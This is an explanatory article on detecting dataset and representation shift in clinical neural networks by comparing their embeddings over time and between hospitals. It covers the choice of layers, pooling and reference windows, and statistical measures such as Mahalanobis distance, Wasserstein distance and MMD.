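# Monitoring Clinical Neural Networks by Comparing Their Internal Representations Over Time and Between Sites

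## Why a clinical model can keep its accuracy while its reasons change

A clinical neural network is a program that estimates, from a scan or a patient record, how likely a patient is to have or develop some condition. Hospitals usually check such a network by comparing its predictions with what happened to the patients. They can also check the intermediate numbers the network computes to make a prediction. Staff collect these numbers for cases on which they know the network works (the reference window) and for later cases or cases from another hospital (the monitoring window), then measure how much the two sets of numbers differ.

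The practice has no settled name, so anyone looking for earlier work has to search under all of the following terms. Engineers who run models use "drift detection", and researchers who move models between hospitals use "domain shift". *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) uses "dataset shift" for cases where a model underperforms because the data it now receives differ from the data used to develop it. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) uses "data shift" and reports that a shift in the inputs does not always lower performance. *Med-SegLens* (2026), which studies networks that outline structures in medical images, uses the narrowest term, "representation shift", for a difference in internal values between two sets of cases or two versions of a model.

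### From a scan to a prediction

A neural network receives a chest X-ray as a grid of brightness values and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the new numbers to the next layer. During training, a program runs the network on labelled cases and gradually adjusts the weights to reduce the error.

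*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a pneumonia detector with a layer of 15 numbers just before the output. The network reduces each X-ray, an image of 224 by 224 pixels, to these 15 numbers and computes its prediction from them. An embedding is such a list of numbers, computed for one case at a chosen layer. The encoder is the part of the network that turns the input into the embedding, and the head is the part that turns the embedding into a prediction.

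In the simplest case the head is a weighted sum. With embedding features z₁, z₂ and so on, it computes

score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

and a fixed S-shaped function converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. Two patients with the same embedding get the same prediction, however different their X-rays look. It follows that whatever in the image affects the prediction must affect the embedding. The reverse does not hold, because the head can give a feature a weight of zero.

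Networks for health records have the same two parts. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes one that predicts acute kidney injury. The network groups a patient's laboratory results, drugs and vital signs into six-hour blocks and carries information from each block to the next through three stacked layers. Its last layer gives the risk for the next 48 hours. Everything before that layer can serve as the encoder.

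### What the usual measures leave out

The most common measure of accuracy for these models is the AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives each patient in a group a risk of 80%, about 80% of them turn out to have the disease. A model can keep its AUROC and lose its calibration, or the reverse. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study of seven kidney-injury models over nine years in which the ranking of patients held steady while the calibration decayed.

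Both measures use only the scores and the outcomes, so they can't show which features of the scan produced the score. A model may therefore rely on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data without being evidence of the disease. Zech and colleagues found that the hospital where an X-ray was taken was a strong shortcut for predicting pneumonia. In their data, 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, against 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health. Ranking the pooled X-rays by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A network could also identify the hospital from the image with more than 99.9% accuracy. A pneumonia detector trained on data from both hospitals reached an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

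That drop could have had other causes, so Zech and colleagues built training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals. When the hospitals had equal pneumonia rates, the detector did as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When the rates differed ten-fold, its AUROC rose at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. In the supplement to their letter, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues describe a hip-fracture model with a similar fault. It depended on the scanner's model and brand and on the date of the order, and its performance fell significantly when researchers compared patients matched on these factors.

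### How the cases can change

X is the input (the scan or record) and Y is the outcome. P(X) is how often each kind of input occurs, and P(Y | X) is how likely the outcome is for a given input.

In covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a review from a working group of the UK medicines regulator, gives an example. A manufacturer's software update to a mammography machine altered the brightness of the images. The AI system that read them then recalled three times as many women for further tests, although neither the system nor the women's health had changed.

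In prevalence shift, which many papers call label shift, the outcome becomes more or less common, but patients with it look the same as before, and so do patients without it. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives seasonal flu as an example. Pure prevalence shift doesn't change the AUROC, because the AUROC compares one sick patient with one well patient and neither group looks different. Calibration gets worse, though. Guan and colleagues describe a model that was trained where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used where 20% do, so its predicted risks are too low.

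Concept drift, or concept shift, is a change in P(Y | X). In *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims*, Ji, Alaa and Sontag (2023) found a concept shift in 2019 data for predicting whether a patient will have an inpatient consultation within three months. The share of patients with congestive heart failure who had one fell from 7.5% to 1.8%, while the share among patients in general fell much less steeply, from 0.52% to 0.35%, so a heart failure diagnosis in the record became a weaker predictor of a consultation.

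Real events often combine these changes. Rotalinti and colleagues point out that COVID-19 vaccination made the disease less common and also changed the relation between infection and death.

### Frozen models and retrained models

All three kinds of shift are changes in the cases and can happen without any change in the model. Most models in clinical use are frozen between updates. Their weights stay fixed, so the same scan always gives the same embedding and the same prediction. Retraining, by contrast, changes the weights and with them the function from scan to prediction.

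The literature does not always distinguish these. Rotalinti and colleagues classify concept drift as "model drift", and the causes they list include doctors revising diagnostic criteria and the manufacturer changing the decision threshold. But their formula for concept drift, a change in P(Y | X), does not involve the model. Revised criteria change the correct answer while a frozen model keeps giving its old one, whereas a new threshold changes the device's decision about the same patient.

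A frozen model computes exactly what it computed before, so saying that it now predicts "for different reasons" can only mean that different features now separate the sick patients from the well ones. A small example with made-up numbers shows how much this can change without affecting the AUROC.

### An example with two features

In a simple example, a frozen head adds two embedding features, each with weight 1. One measures lung opacity, the whitish areas that pneumonia produces on an X-ray. The other measures a mark that portable scanners leave on the image. Hospitals use portable scanners for patients too ill to walk to the radiology department, so the mark can be more common among the sick even though it isn't a sign of pneumonia. Half of the patients are sick and half are well. Within each group, each feature follows a bell curve with variance 1, and the two features are uncorrelated.

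| | Reference period | Later period |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in mean opacity, sick minus well | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Difference in mean scanner mark, sick minus well | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Difference in mean score | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Variance of the score within each group | 2 | 2 |
| AUROC | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Share of the score difference due to opacity | 80% | 20% |

The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient scores higher than a randomly chosen well one. Because the weights are 1, the mean scores of the two groups differ by 1.6 + 0.4 = 2, and because the features are uncorrelated, their variances add up to 2 within each group. The sick patient's score minus the well patient's score therefore has mean 2 and variance 2 + 2 = 4, so its standard deviation is 2. Zero is one standard deviation below the mean, and for a bell curve the probability of landing above that point is 0.84. Swapping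 1.6 and 0.4 leaves the AUROC unchanged because the calculation uses only their sum.

Other checks on the output also fail to detect the change. Suppose that well patients average zero on both features in both periods. Scores then centre on 0 for well patients and 2 for sick patients in both periods, and their spread does not change. Calibration, sensitivity at any threshold and the number of alerts per day also stay the same. The embeddings do change, with average opacity across all patients falling from 0.8 to 0.2 and the average scanner mark rising from 0.2 to 0.8.

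The head still gives the mark a weight of 1, so removing the mark from one patient's image would lower that patient's score by as much as it would have in the reference period. Tests of reliance, which change a feature and recompute the prediction, measure this kind of drop. But more of the model's accuracy now depends on the mark, and the mark can suddenly stop tracking disease, for example if the hospital buys more portable scanners and uses them for everyone on certain wards, sick or not. If the mark still varies from patient to patient but no longer differs between sick and well, the AUROC depends on opacity alone. This would have lowered the AUROC from 0.84 to 0.79 in the reference period, but in the later period it lowers it from 0.84 to 0.58, not far above guessing.

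The exact cancellation is contrived, but an approximate one could also go unnoticed. With 100 sick and 100 well patients, the 95% margin of error around an AUROC of 0.84 is nearly 0.06 in either direction, so one feature's loss could differ considerably from the other's gain without a detectable change in AUROC.

Evidence from real records also suggests that a steady AUROC is weak reassurance. Ji and colleagues examined 1,010 prediction tasks, each covering one outcome in one year, in insurance claims from 2015 to 2020. For every task they trained one model on the previous year and another on the current year, then compared the two on current patients. In 98 tasks the newer model was clearly better, so the older one had gone out of date. The more usual check, whether the older model's AUROC had dropped since the year before, missed 61 of the 98. For colonoscopies in 2020 the older model's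 AUROC had risen, although a model trained on 2020 data did much better. An algorithm that searched for subgroups in which the older model had fallen behind found one in 93.0% of the tasks. The models were logistic regressions without embeddings, so the study is better evidence about the AUROC as an alarm than about what should replace it. In imaging, one chest X-ray model's AUROC stayed flat through the arrival of COVID-19.

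### What retraining adds

Suppose the hospital in the example refits the head on the later patients. With equal variances and no correlation, the best weights are proportional to the differences in means, so the new head gives opacity a weight of 0.4 and the scanner mark a weight of 1.6. The AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.88, so the update looks like a success, but opacity's share of the score difference drops from 20% to 6%. If the mark then stops tracking disease, the AUROC falls to 0.53.

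Retraining can change a model's reasons even when the data stay the same, because training starts from random numbers and different starting numbers lead to different networks. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, trained 50 copies of each of 20 combinations of medical image set and network design, varying only the starting weights of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 networks were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best copy in their group. Yet between 1.2% and 50% of cases, depending on the combination, got different diagnoses from different copies. Some of the test sets were small, which makes differences in accuracy harder to detect. For breast ultrasound, the copies' accuracies differed by up to 16%.

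Disagreement about patients does not prove that the copies use different features. The kidney-injury experiment in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* provides stronger evidence that they do. It tested 15 versions of the network, with five random starts for each of three designs, and their scores on the standard test were close (34.6 to 36.6 on a precision-based scale). The experimenters then shifted the recorded time of day in the test records and deleted blood tests with no direct bearing on the diagnosis. The timing of records and the choice of such tests largely reflect hospital routine. Performance fell by different amounts in different versions. The risk estimates of two networks that differed only in their random start changed to very different degrees, and most of the decisions that flipped were for different patients or different times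 in each network. A version trained without time stamps did just as well on the standard test, so the network did not need them to reach that score.

The same paper describes ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. Their AUROCs varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration on the four familiar camera types but clearly different calibration on the new one. A hospital with only the familiar cameras would have seen no sign of this difference.

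### The sepsis alert at the University of Michigan

Staff do sometimes notice when a model fails. The University of Michigan's hospital used a widely sold model from the records company Epic Systems to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported too many alerts and the hospital switched them off. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the committee that made this decision, attribute the false alerts to the pandemic, which changed the mix of patients and so altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept drift, as described above, because a fever that had pointed to a bacterial infection could now just as well come from a virus.

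The alert counts fit this account but don't prove it. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. A simpler explanation for part of that rise is that hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But the total number of alerts rose by 43% even as the number of patients fell by 35%. The study did not measure whether the alerts were correct, so many of them may have been.

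The nurses noticed the volume of alerts. In the two-feature example, that volume stays the same, so they would have had nothing to report.

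## Choosing which embeddings to record and what to compare them with

To notice a change like the one in the two-feature example, a hospital needs the numbers that go into the head for both past and new cases. It can't always get them, and when it can, it still has to choose which layer to record, which past cases to compare with, and how long to keep the data.

### The model's own embeddings or another encoder's

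A frozen model's own embeddings are the ones to record when checking whether the basis for its predictions has changed, because its head receives no other input. Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology*, trained small networks to find tumours in stained lymph-node slides from one scanner and tested them on slides from two others. Each filter in the last convolutional layer of such a network responds to some pattern in the image. For every filter, they averaged the response over each image and measured how far the distribution of these averages had moved between the training images and the new ones. They then took the mean of these distances over all filters.

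The simplest network correctly classified 88% of images from the familiar scanner, but only 51% from one of the new scanners. The same design trained with random colour changes reached 80% on that new scanner, and its representation shift was much smaller. Both networks received the same slides, so the size of the shift depends on how the network processes the slides as well as on how much the slides differ. Larger shifts generally went with lower accuracy, though not proportionally, because the layers after the measured one also affect accuracy.

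An independent encoder takes no part in the prediction. It may be an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild the image from them, or a larger network trained on many unlabelled images. A difference in its embeddings shows that the images have changed, but the change may not affect the monitored model's predictions. The encoder may also leave out a detail that the model relies on, so unchanged embeddings don't show that the model is unaffected.

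There is still a case for using a separate encoder. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues point out in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) that a model trained for one task mainly keeps the information that task needs, and may therefore be poor at detecting a new scanner. They compared five encoders, including the monitored model's own and one with random weights. With 250 mammography exams from an altered mix of scanners, a test on the model's outputs detected 25% of the changes, while tests on embeddings detected at least 80% with every encoder except the random one. The model's own embeddings therefore contained information about the scanner that hardly showed in its outputs. For prevalence shift, the outputs did better than any embeddings, so it makes sense to record both.

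Independent encoders also differ in how strongly their embeddings cluster by medical centre. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* (2026) compared several pathology encoders and found weak clustering for CONCH and KEEP, which had learned from images paired with text, and the strongest clustering for KAIKO. A change of laboratory would probably shift KAIKO's embeddings more than CONCH's, so two hospitals can't compare the sizes of their shifts unless they use the same encoder.

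A hospital that buys a closed product may receive only its scores. The hospital can then run an independent encoder on the same scans and store those embeddings with the vendor's scores. This can reveal that the images or the scores have changed, but not which features inside the product now separate sick patients from well ones. The hospital would need the product's own embeddings to learn that, and it can ask for them in the purchase contract.

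### Which layer

Early layers respond to edges, texture and brightness, and later layers combine these into larger structures. Scanners and stains mostly alter brightness, colour and texture, so early layers should register these changes. Shirokikh, Zakazov and colleagues (2020) found indirect evidence for this in brain MRI from six scanner types (*First U-Net Layers Contain More Domain Specific Information Than The Last Ones*). A network that outlined the brain well on one scanner type could fail almost completely on another. In almost all setups, retraining its first three layers on a few scans from the new type improved it more than retraining its last three. The evidence is indirect because the best layers to retrain aren't necessarily the ones where a shift is easiest to measure.

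The best place to measure embeddings can depend on the kind of change being detected. In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained networks on chest X-rays without pacemakers, then measured how far each new X-ray lay from the training cases at every step of the network. At the last hidden layer, where this distance is usually measured, it separated X-rays with pacemakers from those without at an AUROC of only 0.57, compared with 0.75 at the best step. A network trained only on men's X-rays gave similar figures for recognising women's (0.56 and 0.72), but the best step was different. Artificial grey squares were easiest to detect earlier in the network. The best steps were chosen knowing which X-rays were which, so a hospital should expect lower AUROCs than the best-step figures.

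*Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation* (2022) reports that, in a network that outlines COVID-19 damage on lung CT, embeddings from the middle of the network worked best. They recognised scans from other datasets with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.81 for the first block. For artificially distorted scans, the AUROC was 0.86 in the middle and 0.21 in the first block, which is worse than guessing. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that, on photographs of faces, the layer just before the output was more sensitive to shifts in minority groups than the layers before it. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) reports that the best depth varied with the type of image in a medical network trained on images and text.

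Nobody can know in advance what will change, so it is sensible to record an early layer, a middle layer and, most importantly, the layer that feeds the head.

### Class tokens and average pooling

A layer usually produces a list of numbers for each position in the image, and pooling combines these into one list for the whole image. Convolutional networks typically average over all positions. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and computes a list of numbers, called a token, for each patch. It often adds a class token, which gathers information from all the patches. The embedding can be the class token, the average of the patch tokens, or both joined together. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (2026), for example, used the class token alone for the pathology encoder Phikon-v2 but joined it to the patch average for Virchow2.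 The log should state the pooling method as well as the encoder's name, because the same encoder can give different embeddings.

Pooling can erase small findings. Muthyala, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography*, added a faint net-like texture, 32 pixels wide, to chest X-rays and trained a probe (a small classifier) to recognise the altered images from their embeddings. On one large public dataset, five transformers gave these results:

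| Embedding | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|
| Class token | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Average of all patches | 0.50 to 0.53 |
| Average of the patches that contain the texture | above 0.99 |

The same problem occurred in a milder form with real lesions. A probe on the class token of RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on radiology images, detected large lung nodules with an AUROC of 0.85 and small ones with 0.61. Averaging only the patch embeddings around the lesion worked much better, but it requires someone to mark the lesion first.

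An independent encoder's whole-image embedding could stay the same while small nodules become rarer or fainter. The choice of pooling is simpler for the monitored model's own embeddings, which should be pooled exactly as the model's head receives them. If the head receives only the class token, details present only in the patch tokens can't affect the prediction.

Models of health records often make repeated predictions for the same patient, so the choice is when to record an embedding rather than at which position. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes logging an intensive-care warning system in Bern that produced 223,840 records for 212 patients, an average of more than a thousand each. A comparison that treats such records as separate cases mostly reflects the few patients who stayed longest. Recording one embedding per patient at a fixed time,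 such as 24 hours after admission, avoids this.

The log should also include the time since the last blood test. Among the Bern patients whose circulation was about to fail, the average predicted risk was 0.18 when the latest lactate result was less than 2 hours old, but 0.01 when it was more than 22 hours old. A ward that starts testing less often could therefore cause a shift without any change in its patients.

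### Changes in the software before the model

The embedding of a given scan can change even when the model is frozen, because other software opens the scanner's file, resizes the image and rescales its brightness before the model receives it. An update to any of these steps can shift every embedding, and in a comparison of two periods this shift looks just like a change in the patient population.

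*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system installed at six Canadian hospitals, where different versions of the software libraries that run the models processed images differently and gave inconsistent results. The developers now ship each model with ten benchmark exams, and each hospital must reproduce the original predictions on them before using the model.

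Staff can use the same exams to check the embeddings. They keep the original scanner files, run them through the whole processing chain after every update, and compare the new embeddings with the stored ones case by case. Because the files are the same, any difference beyond rounding error comes from the software.

### The reference window

The training data are usually a poor reference, even though the developer already has them. Training fits the weights to those cases, so the network may separate sick from well more cleanly in them than in new patients, and the comparison can show a shift on the first day of use. The training cases may also come from other hospitals. Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, instead use recent local cases on which staff have measured the model's performance. For a chest X-ray model at Massachusetts General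 Hospital, they trained on cases from July to September 2019 and used cases from October to December as the reference. In a comparison between hospitals, the reference cases come from the hospital where the model's performance is known.

That performance needs to be measured within patient groups as well as overall. In the Bern intensive-care unit, the AUROC for respiratory failure was 0.97 in patients under 50 and 0.82 in those aged 65 or older. If the share of older patients rises, the overall AUROC can fall even though the model performs as well as before in each age group.

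A three-month reference window can't cover all the seasons. A full year does, but a single January will differ from it because January has only winter patients. Comparing January with the previous January avoids this problem but leaves only about a twelfth of the reference cases. Merkow and colleagues suggest moving to a new reference once staff have audited the model after a lasting change, or when the season changes. Doing this often can hide gradual drift, because each new reference may differ only slightly from the last while the total distance from the original keeps growing. Keeping the original window and occasionally comparing with it guards against this.

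Each case also needs a record of the scanner, the ward, the patient's age and sex, and the software version. At Massachusetts General, the share of images from portable machines rose from 28% in the reference period to 51% in the later period, which included the COVID-19 pandemic, and the share from inpatients rose from 14% to 28%. Staff need these fields to tell a new mix of patients from a fault in a machine. For example, they can compare portable images only with other portable images and see whether a shift remains.

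The encoder must stay fixed, because retraining it changes what each number in an embedding means. The stored reference embeddings are then useless until someone recomputes them with the retrained encoder.

### What to store and for how long

Storage space is rarely an obstacle to recording pooled embeddings. The encoder that Merkow and colleagues use produces 1,024 numbers per image, which take up about 4 kilobytes. At one embedding per study, their two years of chest X-rays, some 90,000 studies, would take up less than 400 megabytes. Storing every patch token would multiply this by the number of patches, often several hundred or more.

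Privacy sets tighter limits on what to record. In the study by Roschewitz and colleagues, embeddings revealed changes in the proportion of women among the patients, so they evidently carry information about sex. It is safest to treat embeddings as patient data, even after removing names. Kadoury and colleagues keep images and models inside each hospital, log who accessed what and why, and set schedules for retention and destruction. They adopted these rules after a privacy assessment under Québec's health-information law.

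Noori and colleagues propose a standard log, MedLog, with one record per prediction. Each record contains the model version, the inputs, the outputs and, where possible, the patient's outcome. For large inputs such as scans, it holds a pointer to the file instead of a copy. An optional field for internal artefacts could hold the embeddings. Hospitals can keep full detail for a trial period or after a major update, then keep only a sample. They can also delete detailed artefacts sooner than summaries.

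A hospital has to keep the embeddings from the reference window for as long as it uses the model, because every later comparison uses them. It could reduce older monitoring windows to averages and spreads, but some tests for a shift compare individual cases and would no longer work on those windows. It can store a pointer to the scan instead of the embedding only if it also keeps the exact model and preprocessing software, which is unlikely with a vendor's product that updates itself.

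### CheXstray, an early full design

Soin, Merkow and colleagues (2022) combined most of these choices for chest X-rays in *CheXstray*. They started with a network trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford, and retrained its final layers on images from 2007 to 2012 in PadChest, a Spanish hospital's collection that includes scan dates. They used the PadChest images from 2013 as the reference window and treated those from 2014 as images from new patients, grouped into 30-day windows.

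CheXstray compares three kinds of data: details stored with the scan (such as age, sex, view and exposure), the embedding from a separate autoencoder, and the model's scores for ten findings. It measures the difference in each feature, puts the differences on a common scale and adds them up, giving more weight to features whose differences had tracked the model's AUROC on the 2013 data. This total, the concordance score, falls as the new images differ more from the reference.

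In unaltered 2014 data, neither the AUROC nor the concordance score dropped visibly. The experimenters therefore created three problems:

- **Hard cases.** They replaced the daily exams with ones that the model had scored badly. Concordance fell along with performance.
- **Side views.** They added side-view images, which the model had not learned to read. The AUROC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85, and to about 0.75 when only side views remained. Concordance fell at both points.
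- **Children.** They added children's X-rays without any stored details, so only the autoencoder and the scores could register the change. Concordance fell sharply, the AUROC for pneumonia less so.

The hard cases are weak evidence that embeddings and scores can reveal a change by themselves, because the experimenters had also used badly scored cases to set the weights, and choosing cases by their scores changes the scores directly. The side views could have been detected from a single stored field, the view. The children's X-rays are better evidence, but they also show that the size of the drop is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy. In real data from the pandemic, high values from the successor system, MMC+, accompanied improvements for some findings and declines for others. CheXstray also can't show whether the model's reasons have changed, because its autoencoder is independent of the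 model.

| Question | Embeddings to record | What to compare them with |
|---|---|---|
| Have the images changed? | An independent encoder's, or the model's own from several layers | Recent local cases from the same season and ward |
| Have the features behind the prediction changed? | The model's own, from the layer that feeds the head, pooled as the head receives them | Recent local cases with known performance |
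| Have small findings changed? | Patch tokens from the region of the finding | The same region in reference cases |
| Has the software before the model changed? | The model's own, for a fixed set of stored exams | The same exams before the update |
| Does a new model version represent cases differently? | Both versions' embeddings | Each other, on the same cases |

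## Measuring whether the embeddings of new patients differ from the old

A reference window and a monitoring window contain different patients, so staff can't compare their embeddings case by case, as they can with stored benchmark exams. They have to compare the distributions instead, meaning how often each kind of embedding occurs in each window. A measure of shift expresses the difference as one number, and a two-sample test estimates how often a number at least that large would occur if both windows came from the same distribution.

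The two-feature example from the first section is a good test of these measures because its AUROC stays at 0.84 while the features behind it change. In this moving-mean version, the average over all patients goes from 0.8 for opacity and 0.2 for the scanner mark to 0.2 for opacity and 0.8 for the scanner mark.

The change is harder to detect in a slightly altered example, the fixed-mean version. Sick patients average (0.8, 0.2) and well patients (−0.8, −0.2) in the reference period, and these averages later become (0.2, 0.8) and (−0.2, −0.8). The gaps between sick and well are the same as before, so the AUROC is still 0.84 in both periods. But the average over all patients is now zero in both periods, and only the spread changes. Each feature's variance is the within-group variance of 1 plus the squared distance of the group averages from zero, so the variances go from (1.64, 1.04) to (1.04,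 1.64). The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 in both periods.

### Distance between means and Mahalanobis distance

The simplest measure averages each feature over each window and takes the straight-line distance between the two lists of averages, x̄ and ȳ. Features with a large scale dominate this distance, and a group of strongly correlated features counts several times over. The Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis corrected for both in the 1930s with the covariance matrix S, here that of the reference embeddings:

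D = √[(x̄ − ȳ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x̄ − ȳ)]

For a single feature, D is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. It is 0.80 in the moving-mean version. In the fixed-mean version, x̄ and ȳ are equal, so D is 0 and no other measure based only on means can detect a difference either.

Another version measures each new patient's distance from the reference mean, as Anthony and Kamnitsas did for X-rays with pacemakers, then averages the squared distances over the window. This average is sensitive to spread and rises from 2 to 2.21 in the fixed-mean version. It can still miss a change when a wider spread in one feature offsets a narrower spread in another.

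Both versions need S⁻¹, which is a practical problem for long embeddings. With 1,024 features, S has about 525,000 distinct entries, and it can be inverted only if the reference window has more cases than features. Otherwise, analysts have to reduce the number of features first or add a small constant to the diagonal of S.

### Wasserstein distance

The Wasserstein distance, which takes its name from the mathematician Leonid Vaserstein, is the least average distance that the values in one window have to move to match those in the other. For one feature and two windows of n cases each, the calculation is short. Sort the values in each window, pair the smallest with the smallest and so on up to the largest, and average the gaps:

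W = (1/n) Σ |x₍ᵢ₎ − y₍ᵢ₎|

This covers the whole distribution of the feature, including its spread. In the fixed-mean version W is 0.23 for each feature.

Calculating W exactly across hundreds of features is slow and needs very many cases, so analysts usually compute it for each feature separately and average the results. That average does not measure how the features occur together. Suppose that sick patients average 0.5 and well patients −0.5 on both opacity and the mark, which again gives an AUROC of 0.84. Later, the mark averages −0.5 in sick patients and 0.5 in well patients. The overall distribution of each feature is unchanged, so W is 0 for both, but the AUROC has dropped to 0.5.

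### Representation shift in tissue images

Stacke and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance in their filter-by-filter comparison of tissue slides. If Wᵢ is the distance between the reference and new distributions of filter i's average response per image, and the layer has L filters, the representation shift is

R = (1/L) Σ Wᵢ

The slides came from CAMELYON17, a public collection from five medical centres. Three centres used the same type of scanner, and the networks trained on images from it. The other two centres each used a different scanner. The experiment covered two network designs and several ways of preparing the images, with three training runs for each. The larger design, a cut-down GoogLeNet, was 87% accurate on images from the scanner used in training, but only 60% and 74% accurate on images from the other two. Randomly changing the images' colours during training raised the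 two lower figures to 85% and 83%.

The paper describes a clear negative correlation between shift and accuracy but gives no coefficient. R has the units of the filter responses, so a network with larger responses has a larger R for the same relative change. Comparing R between data sets for one network is therefore safer than comparing it between networks.

*Measuring Domain Shift for Deep Learning in Histopathology* (Stacke, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2021) extended the measure to every layer, reported a high correlation with the drop in performance, and also tried two alternatives to the Wasserstein distance. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz, 2024) reports that the strength of the correlation depended on the layer, model, data set and distance used.

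A later study by a partly overlapping team, *Detecting domain shift in multiple instance learning for digital pathology* (Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues, 2023), found a weaker relation. The team used a model that processes a whole slide as thousands of patches and gives each patch an attention score, which sets how much the patch counts. They trained ten copies on CAMELYON slides to find breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, then compared the familiar test slides with 302 slides from a hospital in another country, and with subsets of those 302 by type of operation and type of cancer.

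For each copy, they correlated the measured shift with the drop in the Matthews coefficient, which scores yes-or-no predictions from −1 to 1. The average correlation for representation shift was between 0.41 and 0.56, depending on the features used. The Fréchet distance did better, at 0.49 to 0.70. It compares the means μ and the covariance matrices C of the two sets:

‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½)

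Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Both measures worked best on features averaged over the 64 patches with the highest attention scores, and less well on the layer that feeds the output. This suggests also recording these averaged features when the aim is to anticipate a loss of accuracy.

Even a correlation of 0.70 accounts for only about half of the variation in the drop, and it is based on a handful of overlapping slide sets per copy. A distance also has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether performance will rise or fall. The copies did better on the new hospital's slides of ductal cancer, the most common type, than on the familiar slides (AUROC 0.92 against 0.87).

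### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions and includes the relations between features. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference in average value between the two distributions that any function from a chosen family can produce. The user chooses the family by choosing a kernel, a formula k(x, y) for how similar two embeddings are. The squared MMD is then

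MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

The first average is over pairs of reference cases, the second over pairs of new cases, and the third over pairs with one of each. If the windows come from the same distribution, cases are as similar across windows as within them, and the terms cancel.

The linear kernel is the product x·y, which multiplies the embeddings feature by feature and adds up. With it, MMD is just the distance between the means, so it is 0 in the fixed-mean version. The kernel (x·y)² compares the averages of all products of two features instead. When the means are zero, these averages are the variances and the covariance. Opacity squared averages 1.64 before and 1.04 after, the mark squared does the opposite, and opacity times the mark averages 0.16 both times. The squared MMD is therefore

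0.6² + (−0.6)² + 2 × 0² = 0.72

The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical embeddings and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Statistical papers such as *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) call a kernel characteristic if its MMD is 0 only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but the linear kernel and (x·y)² are not.

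With σ = 1, the squared MMD in the fixed-mean version is about 0.011, far below 0.72, although the data are the same. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, values from different kernels are not comparable. The value also depends on σ. The Gaussian kernel behaves almost like the linear one and mostly compares means when σ is very large, while a very small σ makes each case similar only to itself. Many analysts set σ to the median distance between pairs of cases.

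A permutation test converts the raw value into a probability:

1. Compute the squared MMD between the two windows.
2. Pool all the cases and deal them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the squared MMD between these groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 999.
5. Count the random splits whose value is at least as large as the real one, add 1, and divide by the number of splits plus 1.

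If 9 of the 999 splits reach the real value, p is 10/1,000, or 0.01. This works because, if nothing has changed, it makes no difference which cases are labeled "new". *Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features* (2024) notes that the rate of false alarms is then correct for any number of cases, as long as the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Including several scans of one patient breaks this condition. One remedy is to shuffle whole patients instead of individual scans.

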